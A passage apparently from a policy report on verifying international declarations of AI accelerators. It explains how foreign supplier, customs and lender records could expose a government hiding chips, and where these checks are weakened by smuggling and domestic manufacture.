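Accelerators usually leave records in several countries, and a government cannot rewrite the foreign ones. If it tells a company to hide 50,000 accelerators that cost $2.25 billion, the company can't just delete them from its asset register, because the money has left its bank account. It has to give a false explanation for the payment or for what happened to the machines.

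| False explanation | Foreign record that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| The company never bought the accelerators | The supplier's shipping list and its bank records |
| It bought ordinary servers | The supplier's invoice, with models and serial numbers |
| It exported the accelerators | Customs and tax records in the destination country |
| They never existed, although it borrowed against them | A foreign lender's equipment list |
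| It sold them to a domestic company, which scrapped them | Often none |

The last explanation is the hardest to disprove, because everything after the original purchase happened inside the country. This is another reason to keep every retired accelerator in the national total until the government proves that it was exported or destroyed.

This rule also gives the examiner a minimum total without any assumption about price. Suppose foreign suppliers' lists show that the country that declared 900,000 H100-equivalents received 760,000, and it can prove that it exported 20,000 and destroyed 10,000. It should have at least 730,000 foreign-made H100-equivalents left. If its declaration lists only 690,000 foreign-made ones, then 40,000 are missing, and the suppliers can provide their serial numbers. This smaller gap is much stronger evidence than the 50,000 excess in the financial estimate.

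Accounts published before any agreement would be hard to change, because investors and foreign regulators would already have copies. A government that began planning early could falsify new records as they were created, but it would have to do so for years while the company dealt with foreign suppliers and lenders.

Smuggled chips weaken this check because the supplier's list has them under the wrong country. Domestically made chips weaken it further. Huawei makes accelerators in China and sells them mainly to Chinese customers, so the maker, buyer, bank and tax office may all be under the same government. Foreign suppliers of manufacturing equipment or components could help an examiner estimate how many chips Huawei made, but they wouldn't know who received them.

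Other governments would have a similar problem with the United States, because Nvidia, most of the large buyers and many of their lenders are American. The best foreign records would probably come from chip manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies, two of them South Korean, make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. Their production records could show that the declared world total was too low, but an American buyer could still hide where the finished accelerators went.

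For chips that a country makes and uses itself, other governments would have to rely more on their own intelligence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers. They expect national intelligence agencies to search for attempts to evade the registry and report what they find to the international body in charge, as the agencies already do for nuclear weapons technology. If an agency told inspectors about a building missing from the company's books, the inspectors could ask to visit it.
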